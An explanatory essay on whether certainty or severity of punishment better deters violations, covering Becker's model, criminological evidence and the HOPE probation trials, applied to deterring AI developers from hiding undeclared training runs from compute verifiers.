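# Certainty versus Severity of Punishment in Deterring AI Governance Violations

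## How the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty combine

Deterrence prevents violations by threatening a sanction, so it works only on people who care about the sanction. A physical barrier such as a lock can stop even a burglar who does not care about prison. Criminologists and economists usually describe the threat by its certainty (how likely the punishment is), its severity (how harsh it is) and its celerity (how soon it follows the violation). An authority can increase any of the three, but the costs of doing so differ greatly, and writers on punishment have argued since the eighteenth century about which matters most.

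Anyone who writes rules for artificial intelligence (AI) faces the same choice. A training run is the long computation in which a developer builds an AI model from data. The most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes thousands of chips running for several months as the scale that an international agreement might cover. Suppose such an agreement obliges developers to report every run of that size, so that outsiders can test the model for dangerous abilities. A developer that is in a hurry or expects to fail the tests might prefer an undeclared training run, which is a run that it conceals although the rules require it to report it. It could disguise the run as other work in a data centre that the authorities know about, or hide it in one that they don't. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre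 Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the first case, in which an operator (the party that runs the chips) tries to disguise the training and a verifier (the party that checks what the chips are doing) looks for the rhythm of training in the building's power consumption.

The party behind the verifier can deter the developer either by catching more hidden runs or by imposing heavier penalties for the ones it catches.

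Certainty, p, is the probability that the authorities both detect a violation and punish it. A verifier may detect nine hidden runs in ten, but if governments punish only half of the runs it detects, p is 0.45. Severity, f, is the loss that the sanction imposes on the violator, measured in money or its equivalent, so a prison term counts as the earnings and freedom that the prisoner loses. The gain, g, is the violator's net benefit from a successful violation, before any sanction.

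### Beccaria and Bentham

The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), held that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that people hope to escape. He attributed this to human nature, arguing that people shrink from "the smallest inevitable evil" but easily hope to escape punishment when they have seen others do so.

From this, Beccaria derived a limit on severity. A punishment is severe enough once it outweighs the benefit the offender expects from the crime, after allowing for how certain the punishment is and for the loss of the proceeds. He called anything harsher tyrannical. He also thought that people get used to harsh punishments, so that after a century of cruelty they fear the wheel no more than they once feared prison. He argued that quick punishment fixes the link between crime and consequence in people's minds,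 while late punishment strikes them as a terrible sight with no obvious connection to the crime. He offered no data for these claims.

In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Jeremy Bentham argued that a penalty must increase as the chance of escaping it increases. If a crime brings in £10 and the offender has an even chance of escaping, a £10 penalty deters only as much as a certain penalty of £5, so the legislator must raise it to £20 to match the profit. Bentham wanted a further increase when punishment is delayed. By the same rule, the more certain the punishment is, the smaller it can be. He observed that if punishment were completely certain, taking away the proceeds would be enough, since nobody would go to the trouble of committing a crime whose proceeds he was sure to lose.

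### Becker's model

Beccaria and Bentham treated the chance of punishment mostly as a given, to which the legislator adjusts the penalty. The economist Gary Becker asked how much certainty an authority should buy. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, starts from the ordinary economic account of choice. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so is higher than the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility here is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With g for the proceeds of the offence, the expected utility of offending is

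EU = p × U(g − f) + (1 − p) × U(g).

The offender keeps the whole gain from the offence unless caught, which happens with probability p and subtracts a penalty f from that gain. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive.

The expression becomes simpler for a risk-neutral offender, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. Utility is then just money, EU is g − pf, and a person with nothing better to do than stay honest is deterred when

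p × f > g.

Here f must include everything the violator loses, including confiscated proceeds. Suppose the authorities always seize the gain, g, from violators they catch and add a separate fine, F. Then f is g + F, and the condition becomes F > g(1 − p)/p. When the chance of detection, p, is 0.5, the extra fine must exceed the gain, as in Bentham's £20 example. At p = 0.9 it need only exceed a ninth of the gain, and at p = 1 any fine is enough. Stolen money is easier to confiscate than an AI model, though, because a developer may have copied the finished model elsewhere, or already profited from it, by the time anyone intervenes.

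So far this describes only the offender. Becker's larger question was what society should do, and for that he wrote down the total loss that crime and its control impose:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O.

O is the number of offences. D is the net damage they do, which Becker defined as the harm to others minus the gain to the offenders. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, and it rises with p, the fraction of offences punished. American police and courts cost more than $3 billion in 1965, and spending on the major felonies was about $500 per reported offence. The last term is the cost of the punishments. There are pO of them, each costs the offender f, and b converts that into a cost to society. For fines, b is about zero because the offender's loss is someone else's gain. For prison, b is above one because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards and the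 building.

Economists have disputed the first term. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that society puts any positive value on a murderer's or arsonist's gain from the crime. The objection is weaker for offences that are by-products of useful work, and a hidden training run might well produce a useful model. The economic model's best-known result does not depend on whether society values the offender's gain.

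### Why rare, heavy punishment comes out cheapest

Imagine a thousand firms, each of which could gain $90,000 by breaking some rule. An inspection costs $20,000 and always exposes a violation, and a fine always follows. The authority can choose among these policies:

| Share of firms inspected (p) | Fine (f) | Expected fine (p × f) | Cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20 million |
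| 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $200,000 |

In every row, the expected fine of $100,000 exceeds the gain of $90,000, so a risk-neutral firm would not offend. No firm pays a fine, and the rows differ only in the cost of inspections, which is a hundred times lower in the bottom row than in the top one. There is no reason to stop at 1 per cent, because one inspection a year, with a fine of $100 million, would deter just as well for $20,000.

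Becker showed that if the number of offences depends only on the product of the chance of conviction, p, and the penalty, f, the authority can cut p and raise f to compensate. This lowers C, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and leaves the rest of the loss function unchanged, so the loss is smallest when p is arbitrarily close to zero and f is enormous. For risk-neutral offenders and costly detection, his result therefore favours severity over certainty, although people often cite him in support of the reverse. The case for rare, heavy punishment is stronger still if offenders are risk-averse, meaning that they dislike a gamble more than a sure loss of the same average size. Becker thought the same reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh penalties with a low chance of conviction, since policemen, judges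 and juries cost money and a harsher statute costs very little.

### What it means if offenders fear p more than f

Becker knew that people with experience of the courts believed offences responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and that early studies of American felonies mostly supported this view. He explained the pattern by arguing that offenders must be risk-preferring.

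A firm in the top row of the table faces a certain loss of $100,000 if it offends, while a firm in the bottom row faces a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10 million, which is the same loss on average. Someone who likes risk prefers the gamble, so penalties closer to the certain end of the table deter that person more. In Becker's algebra, a 1 per cent rise in p deters more than a 1 per cent rise in f exactly when the last dollars of a penalty hurt less than the first ones. When offenders like risk, the cheapest policy no longer drives p towards zero, and the best values of p and f are both moderate.

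"Risk-preferring" is a label for a pattern of responses, which can appear even in people who don't enjoy risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that much of the pain of prison may come at the start. Even a short stay carries stigma, and people discount years that lie far in the future, so doubling a sentence does not make it seem twice as bad to the offender. Beccaria explained the pattern differently. He thought that hope leads people to underrate a punishment they might escape.

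It matters which of these explanations is right, because none of them automatically applies to a company or a government. A firm facing a fine has no distant years in prison to discount, and it can hire people to estimate p. If AI developers are close to risk-neutral, raising p deters them about as much as raising f by the same proportion. The case for relying on certainty then has to rest on the cost of detection and the limits on raising f.

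Becker briefly mentioned the opposite policy but rejected it because it ignores what policing and punishment cost. If deterrence were the only aim, he wrote, the authority could raise the chance of being caught close to 1 and set the penalty just above the gain from the offence, and so reduce offences almost at will. Stigler thought near-certain detection was feasible but very expensive. He said that enough policemen could identify almost every speeding car, and that the hunts after the great English train robbery and the assassination of Martin Luther King suggested that few crimes would go unsolved if pursued with determination. Societies pay for that only when the crime is of enormous importance. Someone who thinks an undeclared run of a dangerous AI model is that important will take near-certain detection more seriously than Becker did. His own analysis also gives some support for it,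 since the best chance of being caught and the best penalty both rise when offences do more damage. For this reason, he thought Bentham's rule of trading one against the other held only where the authority cannot choose both.

### What keeps penalties from rising without limit

A firm that owns $2 million can lose only $2 million, even if the fine is $10 million. At an inspection rate of 1 per cent, its expected loss is $20,000, which is less than the $90,000 it gains by breaking the rule, so it breaks it. To deter the firm, the authority must inspect more than 4.5 per cent of the time, which is the gain divided by the firm's wealth. The larger the gain relative to the violator's wealth, the higher the chance of being caught (p) has to be, however large the statutory fine. Becker put no formal ceiling on fines, but Polinsky and Shavell do. They find that for risk-neutral people the best fine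 is the offender's entire wealth, with p only as high as is needed at that fine. They also use the limit to explain prison, since most people who commit serious crimes have too little money for a fine to deter them.

In practice, fines rarely come near this ceiling. Polinsky and Shavell note that American penalties for corporate health and safety violations are often tiny compared with the companies' assets. They conclude that governments could double many fines, inspect less and deter as much as before. This is the modern argument for severity. It is a good argument for large, solvent companies, but it leaves out the other effects of heavy penalties.

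If minor violations carry the same maximum penalty as serious ones, offenders lose an incentive to stop at the minor ones. Economists call this incentive marginal deterrence. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if the law executes people for both assault and murder, it gives an assailant no reason to stop short of murder. Beccaria had earlier warned that equal punishments for unequal crimes leave nothing to discourage the worse one, and Bentham made the same point about housebreakers who might kill a witness. In AI governance, if every undeclared training run brings the maximum penalty, a developer that has decided to hide a small run has no further reason to keep it small.

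Very heavy penalties can also lower p. Becker conceded that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems out of proportion, so each conviction costs more to obtain as f rises. Beccaria had predicted that excessively cruel laws would let offenders go unpunished, and English law of the period gives this some support, since it prescribed death for many lesser offences but the courts seldom imposed it. Offenders who face ruin will also spend more to avoid being caught. The table's least realistic assumption is probably the one in its bottom row, that a fine of $10 million would follow every detected violation as reliably as a fine of $100,000.

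Mistakes complicate matters further. Let e₁ be the chance that a violator who comes under investigation gets off, and e₂ the chance that an innocent party under investigation receives the sanction. Polinsky and Shavell show that a risk-neutral person then offends if

g > (1 − e₁ − e₂) × p × f.

Deterrence weakens when violators escape punishment. It also weakens when people who comply are punished, because someone who may suffer the penalty anyway gains less by obeying. If a tenth of violators escape and a tenth of those who comply are punished, deterrence falls by a fifth.

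For technical checks, the usual measure is the false-alarm rate, which is how often a check flags an operator who has complied. Suppose the rate is 1 per cent in the example, all the firms are innocent, and the authority fines every firm that the check flags. If it inspects every firm, ten firms wrongly pay $100,000 each per round. If it inspects 1 per cent of them, one firm wrongly pays $10 million about once in ten rounds. Wrongful fines average $1 million a round either way, so greater certainty doesn't reduce the total. It does spread the total across more firms, in amounts that a firm can survive paying and recover on appeal, which is better for firms that dislike risk.

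Deterrence also requires the authority to keep monitoring. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models an enforcer that cannot commit to a monitoring schedule in advance. A higher penalty lowers the amount of monitoring needed to deter a violation, which is g/f in the notation above. The enforcer can then monitor less, and in two of the model's regimes a higher penalty does not reduce violations.

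Once lawmakers have fixed the maximum fine, an enforcer can change only p, the probability of punishment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example based on India's data-protection law. A company saves 10 crore rupees (100 million) a year by not complying, but risks a fine of 250 crore and reputational damage worth another 100 crore. If there is a 15 per cent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator punishes it, the expected cost is 52.5 crore, so the company complies. The break-even probability is only 2.9 per cent. The chapter concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. The figures are illustrative, and they support Becker at least as well, because a 3 per cent chance is enough only when the total loss is about 35 times what the company saves.

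### When detection becomes cheap

All of this assumes that catching violators is expensive. If each inspection in the table cost $20 instead of $20,000, checking all thousand firms would cost $20,000 and checking ten would cost $200. The rare-inspection policy would then save $19,800 instead of $19.8 million.

Strictly speaking, Becker's result still holds. For risk-neutral firms with unlimited wealth, flawless courts and no lesser offence to choose, the bottom row is still the cheapest at any inspection cost above zero. But the saving is now so small that almost any of the problems with heavy penalties outweighs it. Polinsky and Shavell show formally that, for risk-averse people, the best fine is below the maximum if raising p costs little enough. If raising p costs nothing, the best p is 1 and the best fine equals the harm done. Becker had already reached the same fine for the case of free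 detection. He added that where an offence always does more harm than it brings in gain, the penalty only has to be high enough to eliminate the offence. He also suggested that punishments might have grown milder over the years because fingerprinting, ballistics and better-run courts made convictions cheaper.

The AI argument applies this reasoning to chips. Kimpson and colleagues conclude, from simulated data, that a modest power meter outside the operator's control could make hidden training in a monitored data centre both detectable and expensive to disguise. If so, the meter would raise p and reduce g, and because it runs continuously, the authorities would have fewer occasions to relax. This is highly uncertain. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that many of the technologies for checking AI agreements still had to be built or tested against determined opponents, and detection raises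 p only if somebody acts on it. The penalty may also need to be large even when punishment is nearly certain. At p = 0.95, it must still exceed the gain by about 5 per cent, and the gain from a frontier model could be very large.

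## Longer sentences and more police: the evidence from crime

Most of the evidence on whether offenders respond more to likelier punishment or to heavier punishment comes from ordinary crime. Researchers often express the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime that follows a 1 per cent change in something else. If the elasticity of crime with respect to sentence length is −0.5, making sentences 10 per cent longer reduces crime by about 5 per cent.

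The first statistical studies, in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly compared American states. Researchers measured certainty as prison admissions per reported crime, and severity as the median time that prisoners served. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) reports that these studies consistently found less crime where punishment was more certain, and generally found no systematic link between crime and severity. Durlauf and Nagin don't trust the result, because crime also affects punishment. A wave of burglaries can overwhelm the courts, so that fewer burglars go to prison per burglary. Low certainty then appears to have caused the wave.

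Miscounting crime can produce the same pattern when it isn't real. Suppose two cities of equal size each suffer 10,000 burglaries and send 200 burglars to prison, but the police record 8,000 burglaries in one city and only 4,000 in the other. The second city seems to have half the crime and twice the certainty of prison, although the two are identical. This kind of error may explain some of what Becker attributed to a taste for risk.

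In the 1990s researchers turned to the total number of prisoners, which depends on both the certainty and the severity of punishment. Its effect on crime combines deterrence with incapacitation, which prevents crimes by keeping people behind bars. The more convincing studies use random assignment, or an abrupt change in law or policing that was unrelated to the crime rate.

### Adding years to long sentences

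Under California's three-strikes law of 1994, someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor one. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared people with two such convictions, or "strikes", with people who had faced the same two charges but were convicted of a lesser crime on one of them. They argued that luck largely decided who was in which group, since a case could turn on a good eyewitness or a lenient judge. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes, according to the criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose review *Deterrence* is a standard statement of the case for certainty.

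Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reanalysed Helland and Tabarrok's data and put the difference in arrests at 15 per cent. The threatened sentence had roughly quadrupled, from 64 months to 22 years, so the elasticity is only about −0.12. Roodman doubts even that estimate, because the people with two strikes had averaged 7.57 earlier arrests, compared with 8.53 in the comparison group, and may have been less inclined to crime from the start. Nearly all the difference was in drug arrests, and for the major violent and property crimes it was 0.3 per cent. Some evidence does favour Helland and Tabarrok, who found a similar gap between equivalent groups in Texas, which had a comparable law, but not in Illinois or New York, which did not.

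Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared states over time and found that adopting these laws was associated with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run. They suggest that a few criminals who already faced a very long sentence killed victims and witnesses to avoid being identified. If so, the laws weakened marginal deterrence, as Bentham feared in his example of the housebreakers.

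Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig studied Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia. Under the program, federal prosecutors took over gun cases, especially those against people with felony records, because federal sentences were far longer than Virginia's. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult and juvenile homicide arrests in Richmond, and compared the city's gun homicides with those of cities that had shown similar trends before the program. According to Nagin, they found no apparent deterrent effect.

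In Florida, offenders move from the juvenile courts to the much harsher adult courts on the day they turn 18, and little else about them changes that week, which allows another test of whether harsher punishment deters crime. David Lee and Justin McCrary followed 64,073 young people whom the Florida police had first arrested before the age of 17, and found only a tiny sudden drop in offending at 18, far from statistically significant. Treatment did become harsher at 18, because the chance of another arrest within 30 days was 17.9 per cent after an arrest just before the birthday but 8.4 per cent after an arrest just after it, evidently because more of those arrested after it were in custody.

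Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of about 9,000 young people to check whether teenagers know that the rules change at the age of criminal majority. Young men who reached that age raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on average, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing change in the crimes they admitted to.

The best evidence that more severe punishment deters crime comes from Italy, which released about 22,000 prisoners in August 2006 and suspended up to three years of their sentences. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years had to serve the suspended time on top of the new sentence. The suspended time depended on how long each prisoner had left to serve, and over the next seven months each extra suspended month cut the chance of a return to prison by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5 per cent.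 Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova calculated an elasticity of −0.74, six times the Californian figure. But prisoners with more time suspended had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, which might itself have made them less likely to reoffend. Roodman's best guess is that deterrence explains much of the result, and that a threat addressed to one person by name deters unusually well.

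Nagin interprets the American results as a sign that longer sentences have diminishing returns. He thinks crime falls steeply as sentences first lengthen and then levels off, because the first month in jail deters many people but the two-hundredth deters hardly anyone.

The severity studies therefore apply less widely than they seem to. The Californian and Virginian laws lengthened sentences that were already long, so the studies measured the effect of extra severity where it adds little deterrence. It adds more where the current penalty is trivial, so an authority with such a penalty cannot infer from three strikes that a larger one would be useless.

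### A threat of jail for unpaid fines

*Miracle of the Cells* (Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, 2008) reports a randomised trial of short jail sentences. The trial involved 198 people on probation in New Jersey who had fallen seriously behind on court-ordered fines and other payments. Of these, 69 had ordinary supervision, 66 received a notice that they had violated probation and could go to jail, and 63 received the notice along with closer supervision, community service and help with finding work.

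Within six months, 13 per cent of those under ordinary supervision had paid everything they owed, compared with 39 per cent of those who received only the notice and 34 per cent of those who received the whole programme. Roodman calculates that chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 13 and 39 per cent about once in 2,000 trials. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that the threat of jail caused the higher payment rates.

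Nagin counts the trial as evidence for certainty, because jail was very likely for those who still didn't pay. He also notes that the researchers named the effect after the cells. A certain punishment must still be unpleasant to deter, though it need not be draconian. Strictly speaking, the trial cannot separate the effects of certainty and severity, because probation officers had rarely issued such notices for non-payment alone, so the notice made a sanction both more likely and harsher.

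The circumstances were also favourable, because the researchers chose people who seemed able to pay and the court could see from its own accounts who had not paid. An unpaid fine is easier to detect than a burglary, and in that respect is more like a training run in a closely monitored data centre.

### What more police do

For most crimes, raising the chance of arrest means paying for police. Nagin finds the evidence from sudden changes in police presence most persuasive. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crime rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied the effect of extra police in Washington during the terrorism alerts of 2002 and 2003, which were unrelated to local crime. On high-alert days, the National Mall area reportedly had 50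 per cent more police, and crime there fell significantly.

American federal grants for hiring police allow larger comparisons. Weisburst (2019), in *Safety in Police Numbers*, used data from nearly 7,000 municipalities and controlled for whether police departments applied for grants. A 10 per cent increase in police reduced violent crime by 13 per cent and property crime by 7 per cent. Mello (2019), in *More COPS, less crime*, used the increase in the grant budget to $1 billion in 2009 to compare cities whose applications scored just high enough to win money with cities that fell short. Zidar (2018) summarised the draft results in a conference paper, *Discussion of Mello*. Each extra officer prevented 4.3 violent crimes and 15.4 property crimes, and the benefit was $35 per resident for a cost of $29, a modest net gain.

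*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that more police reduce crime mainly by means other than putting more offenders in prison. In 242 large American cities between 1981 and 2018, each additional officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides, and arrests for serious crimes fell. If the officers had reduced crime mainly by locking people up, those arrests should have risen, at least at first. However, each additional officer also made 7 to 22 more arrests for minor offences such as drinking and drug possession, and Black residents bore a disproportionate share of these.

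Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, estimate an elasticity of about −0.5 for the total cost of crime with respect to police numbers. Comparing this with the −0.12 for three strikes does not show that certainty is four times as powerful as severity, because police numbers are not p, and nobody knows how much 10 per cent more police raises the chance of an arrest. A percentage-point increase in one policy may also cost far more than the same increase in the other.

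Comparing longer sentences and more police at equal cost is fairer. Roodman estimates that by 2010 California was spending about $300 million a year on the extra prison time that three strikes produced, and that the same money spent on police would have prevented about 19,000 crimes a year. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the economic literature, Chalfin and McCrary find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

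The location of patrols also matters. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly chose some of these "hot spots" for roughly twice the usual patrols, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with the others. In a review of nine such evaluations, seven found significant reductions at the hot spots. The review found no evidence that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets, and some of the studies found that crime fell there as well.

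Nagin distinguishes between police acting as sentinels, who deter would-be offenders by being visible where a crime might happen, and police acting as apprehension agents, who catch offenders afterwards. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence. Evidence that catching offenders deters others is limited, and studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not increase arrests, probably because most people call well after the offender has left.

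This is a reason to use the word "certainty" carefully when discussing AI rules. A meter that an operator knows is running resembles a sentinel, while an inquiry that reconstructs a training run months later resembles a detective. The best evidence from crime is for deterrence by sentinels, so it supports the use of meters.

### The cost of an arrest

Before anyone is punished, the police must catch the offender, a prosecutor must bring charges, a court must convict and a judge must impose a sanction. In Becker's model, it makes no difference which of these steps becomes more likely. Nagin points out that nearly all the evidence that certainty deters crime concerns the first step, catching the offender. He therefore restates the principle to say that the certainty of apprehension deters, not the severity of the legal consequence that follows. He adds that this research does not support laws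 that make prison mandatory after an arrest. In *Deterrence Is De Minimis* (2017), Roodman reaches a compatible but more pessimistic conclusion, that longer or more likely prison sentences hardly deter crime in present American conditions.

One explanation is that an arrest hurts whatever the court does later. Friends and family disapprove, and the person may lose a job or a place in the community. Criminologists call these informal sanctions, and Nagin thinks they may far exceed the formal ones. With d for the chance of being caught, a for the informal cost, q for the chance that a formal sanction follows and f for the size of that sanction, the expected cost of an offence is

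d × (a + q × f).

Suppose an arrest alone would cost someone $40,000, and an arrested person then has an even chance of a $10,000 fine. If the police catch one offender in five, the expected cost of offending is 0.2 × ($40,000 + $5,000), or $9,000. Doubling the chance of being caught raises it to $18,000, but doubling the fine raises it only to $10,000. This person will seem to care much more about certainty than severity, even without any liking for risk.

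The effect depends on the offender having something to lose. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes that repeat offenders have already suffered the social consequences of being labelled criminals, so they lose less from another arrest. A developer caught hiding a training run might lose customers, partners and staff, but a government caught running a secret programme might lose little at home, and some of its citizens might admire it.

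### Perceived risk

Tyler (2025) stresses that the perceived chance of punishment influences behaviour most, and that it often differs widely from the actual chance. In October 1967, a new law in Britain made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08 per cent of alcohol in the blood. Road deaths and serious injuries fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but most of the improvement disappeared within a few years. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross suggested that the publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being caught, and that they gradually learned it was lower. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every 2 million miles driven.

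People's tendency to exaggerate rare risks can also help an enforcer. Mapping Ignorance, drawing on later work by Durlauf and Nagin, explains that when people think detection is very unlikely, even a small rise in the perceived risk can greatly change their behaviour. This might account for some of the success of hot-spot patrols. The effect would not last if the patrols were a bluff, and the British experience suggests that a well-publicised AI monitoring system with poor sensors would lose its effect in the same way. A sophisticated operator would probably discover how weak the detection was sooner than British drivers did.

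### Where severity starts to matter

Dölling, Entorf and colleagues (2009), in *Is Deterrence Effective?*, combined 7,822 estimates from 700 studies. The most significant deterrent effects were for minor crimes, administrative offences and breaches of informal social norms. They found no indication that the death penalty deters homicide. They also found that a study's methods influenced its result, which fits Roodman's finding of significant problems in seven of the eight studies of imprisonment and crime he reran. Failing to report a training run is an administrative offence, so the meta-analysis is mildly encouraging for AI rules. However, most administrative offences bring in far less than a frontier model does.

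Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object to treating certainty and severity as rivals. Every punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and swiftness, they argue, and each changes the effect of the others, yet researchers typically study one at a time. Severity may have almost no effect when certainty is low, in which case the authority would do better to catch more people than to keep raising penalties. Finland doubled its maximum sentence for drunk driving to four years in 1950 without an obvious fall in accidents, and Ross explained this in a similar way. He thought people would be more sensitive to the difference between a day in jail and a year if they were sure of being caught.

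In *Certainty, But How Certain?*, Gómez-Bellvís, Piquero and colleagues (2025) asked people in Spain whether they would illegally download a film under different combinations of three levels of severity and four levels of certainty. A harsher sanction affected their intentions when certainty was low or medium, but not when it was zero or total.

Becker's formula predicts the result at zero. The result at total certainty contradicts Ross's guess, probably because even the mildest sanction outweighed the few euros a film is worth. A certain penalty only has to outweigh the gain to deter. Advocates of near-certain detection and mild sanctions hope to create this situation for AI, and the experiment is one of the few to test certainty at that level. But it measured only what people said they would do, and the gain was very small.

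## HOPE probation: short jail stays after every violation

HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, tested frequent detection combined with mild punishment, in the form of short jail stays. Probation lets an offender stay out of prison in exchange for obeying conditions, such as keeping appointments with a probation officer and avoiding drugs. Under ordinary probation in Honolulu in the early 2000s, each officer often supervised more than 180 people. Officers tested for drugs at scheduled appointments, usually once a month, and tended to respond to a failed test with encouragement. Any one violation was therefore unlikely to be punished, but after a long series of them an officer might ask a judge to revoke probation, and the offender could go to prison for years.

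Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) in 2004. Its supporters call the doctrine behind it "swift, certain and fair." Under this doctrine, authorities should respond to every violation quickly and with a modest penalty that the offender knows about in advance.

### From the warning hearing to jail

HOPE began with a warning hearing, at which the judge explained the rules, promised jail for every violation and gave each participant a colour. Participants phoned a hotline every morning, and those who heard their colour had to take a drug test by 2 pm. Tests came about six times a month at first, and less often for people who kept passing. Anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment faced a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically spent a few days in jail before returning to probation. Further violations could bring longer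 stays, and people who kept failing had to enter drug treatment.

Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, describe how the court made this practical. Officers reported a violation on a two-page form instead of writing a long revocation report, and hearings averaged less than seven minutes. Alm started with about 35 people, and the programme took four years to reach 1,500. Hawken and Kleiman think such programmes must grow slowly, because a court can punish every violation only if most people comply. If too many people break the rules at once, the court falls behind, p drops and violations become more attractive.

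HOPE tested short jail stays for single violations combined with the threat of a much heavier penalty for persistent ones. In a sample warning speech, the judge tells participants that those who keep violating may have their probation revoked and serve 5, 10 or 20 years in prison.

### The first trial

In October 2007, Hawken and Kleiman randomly assigned 493 Honolulu probationers whom officers considered likely to fail to either HOPE (330 people) or ordinary probation (163). Over the next year, 21 per cent of the HOPE group were arrested again, compared with 47 per cent of the control group. Judges revoked probation for 7 per cent of the HOPE group and 15 per cent of the control group. They sentenced HOPE participants to an average of 138 days behind bars and the control group to an average of 267. HOPE participants failed an average of 13 per cent of their drug tests, while the control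 group failed 46 per cent even though they knew the test dates in advance.

At first, judges gave different jail terms for the same violation. Hawken and Kleiman report that longer terms did not reduce later violations, and that judges gave more similar sentences once they learned this. The first finding supports the view that severity matters little when punishment is likely, but the judges did not assign jail terms at random.

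In *HOPE II*, Hawken, Kulick and colleagues (2016) later checked how certain the punishment had been. Participants thought that a violation almost always led to a sanction, and officers put the chance at about 90 per cent. Court records showed that about 65 per cent of recorded violations led to a sanction, and officers left some violations unrecorded. Even so, for the first five violations, the sanction rate was about eight times the rate under ordinary probation.

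The chance of punishment for taking a drug once was lower still, because a test had to catch it first. Suppose tests fall at random on 6 of a month's 22 weekdays and a drug remains detectable for three weekdays. A test then catches a single use about 64 per cent of the time. If 65 per cent of failed tests lead to jail, p is about 0.4. The true value of p was probably higher, since officers overlooked missed appointments more readily than failed tests. HOPE made punishment close to certain only for people who kept using drugs. On these assumptions, someone who takes drugs on three separate occasions has about an 80 per cent chance of at least one jail stay.

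The benefits were smaller after 76 months. Hawken and colleagues counted an average of 0.91 new criminal charges per person in the HOPE group and 1.12 in the control group. Most of the difference was in drug charges, with little in property crime. HOPE participants were still half as likely to have returned to prison (13 per cent, against 27 per cent of the control group). By then the court had moved 35 per cent of the control group into HOPE, which may have narrowed the gaps.

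### The four-site trial

The US Justice Department paid for a larger test in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 1,504 people, with 743 randomly assigned to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation.

The counties followed the model closely. Lattimore and colleagues checked them against 11 standards, and every county met at least nine of these at least 60 per cent of the time. The counties punished between 91 and more than 99 per cent of recorded violations, so punishment after detection seems to have been more certain than in Honolulu. Hearings took place later than planned. Only the Texas county held a hearing within three days for at least 60 per cent of violations, but more than three-quarters of violators had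 a hearing within a week. HOPE participants took 26,991 drug tests, compared with 4,942 in the control group.

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
| Spent time in jail | 82% | 56% |
| Average days in jail | 47 | 33 |
| Average cost over 24 months | $14,735 | $11,413 |

None of the overall differences in arrests, revocations and convictions was statistically significant. In Arkansas and Oregon, HOPE participants had their probation revoked sooner than the control group did. HOPE cost more mainly because its participants spent more time in jail and were three times as likely to enter residential drug treatment.

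The programme did change some of the behaviour that officers monitored. In the HOPE group, 30 per cent missed a visit to their probation officer, against 44 per cent of the control group, and fewer failed to pay their fines and fees. Saliva tests at follow-up interviews also suggested less drug use. Humphreys and Kilmer (2020), in *Still HOPEful*, complain that the main journal article on the trial left out drug use, although the researchers had registered it in advance as an outcome and HOPE had significantly reduced it. The criticism is fair, but the saliva evidence is limited. Only 72 HOPE participants and 77 others took the test at 12 months, according to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's register of programme evaluations.

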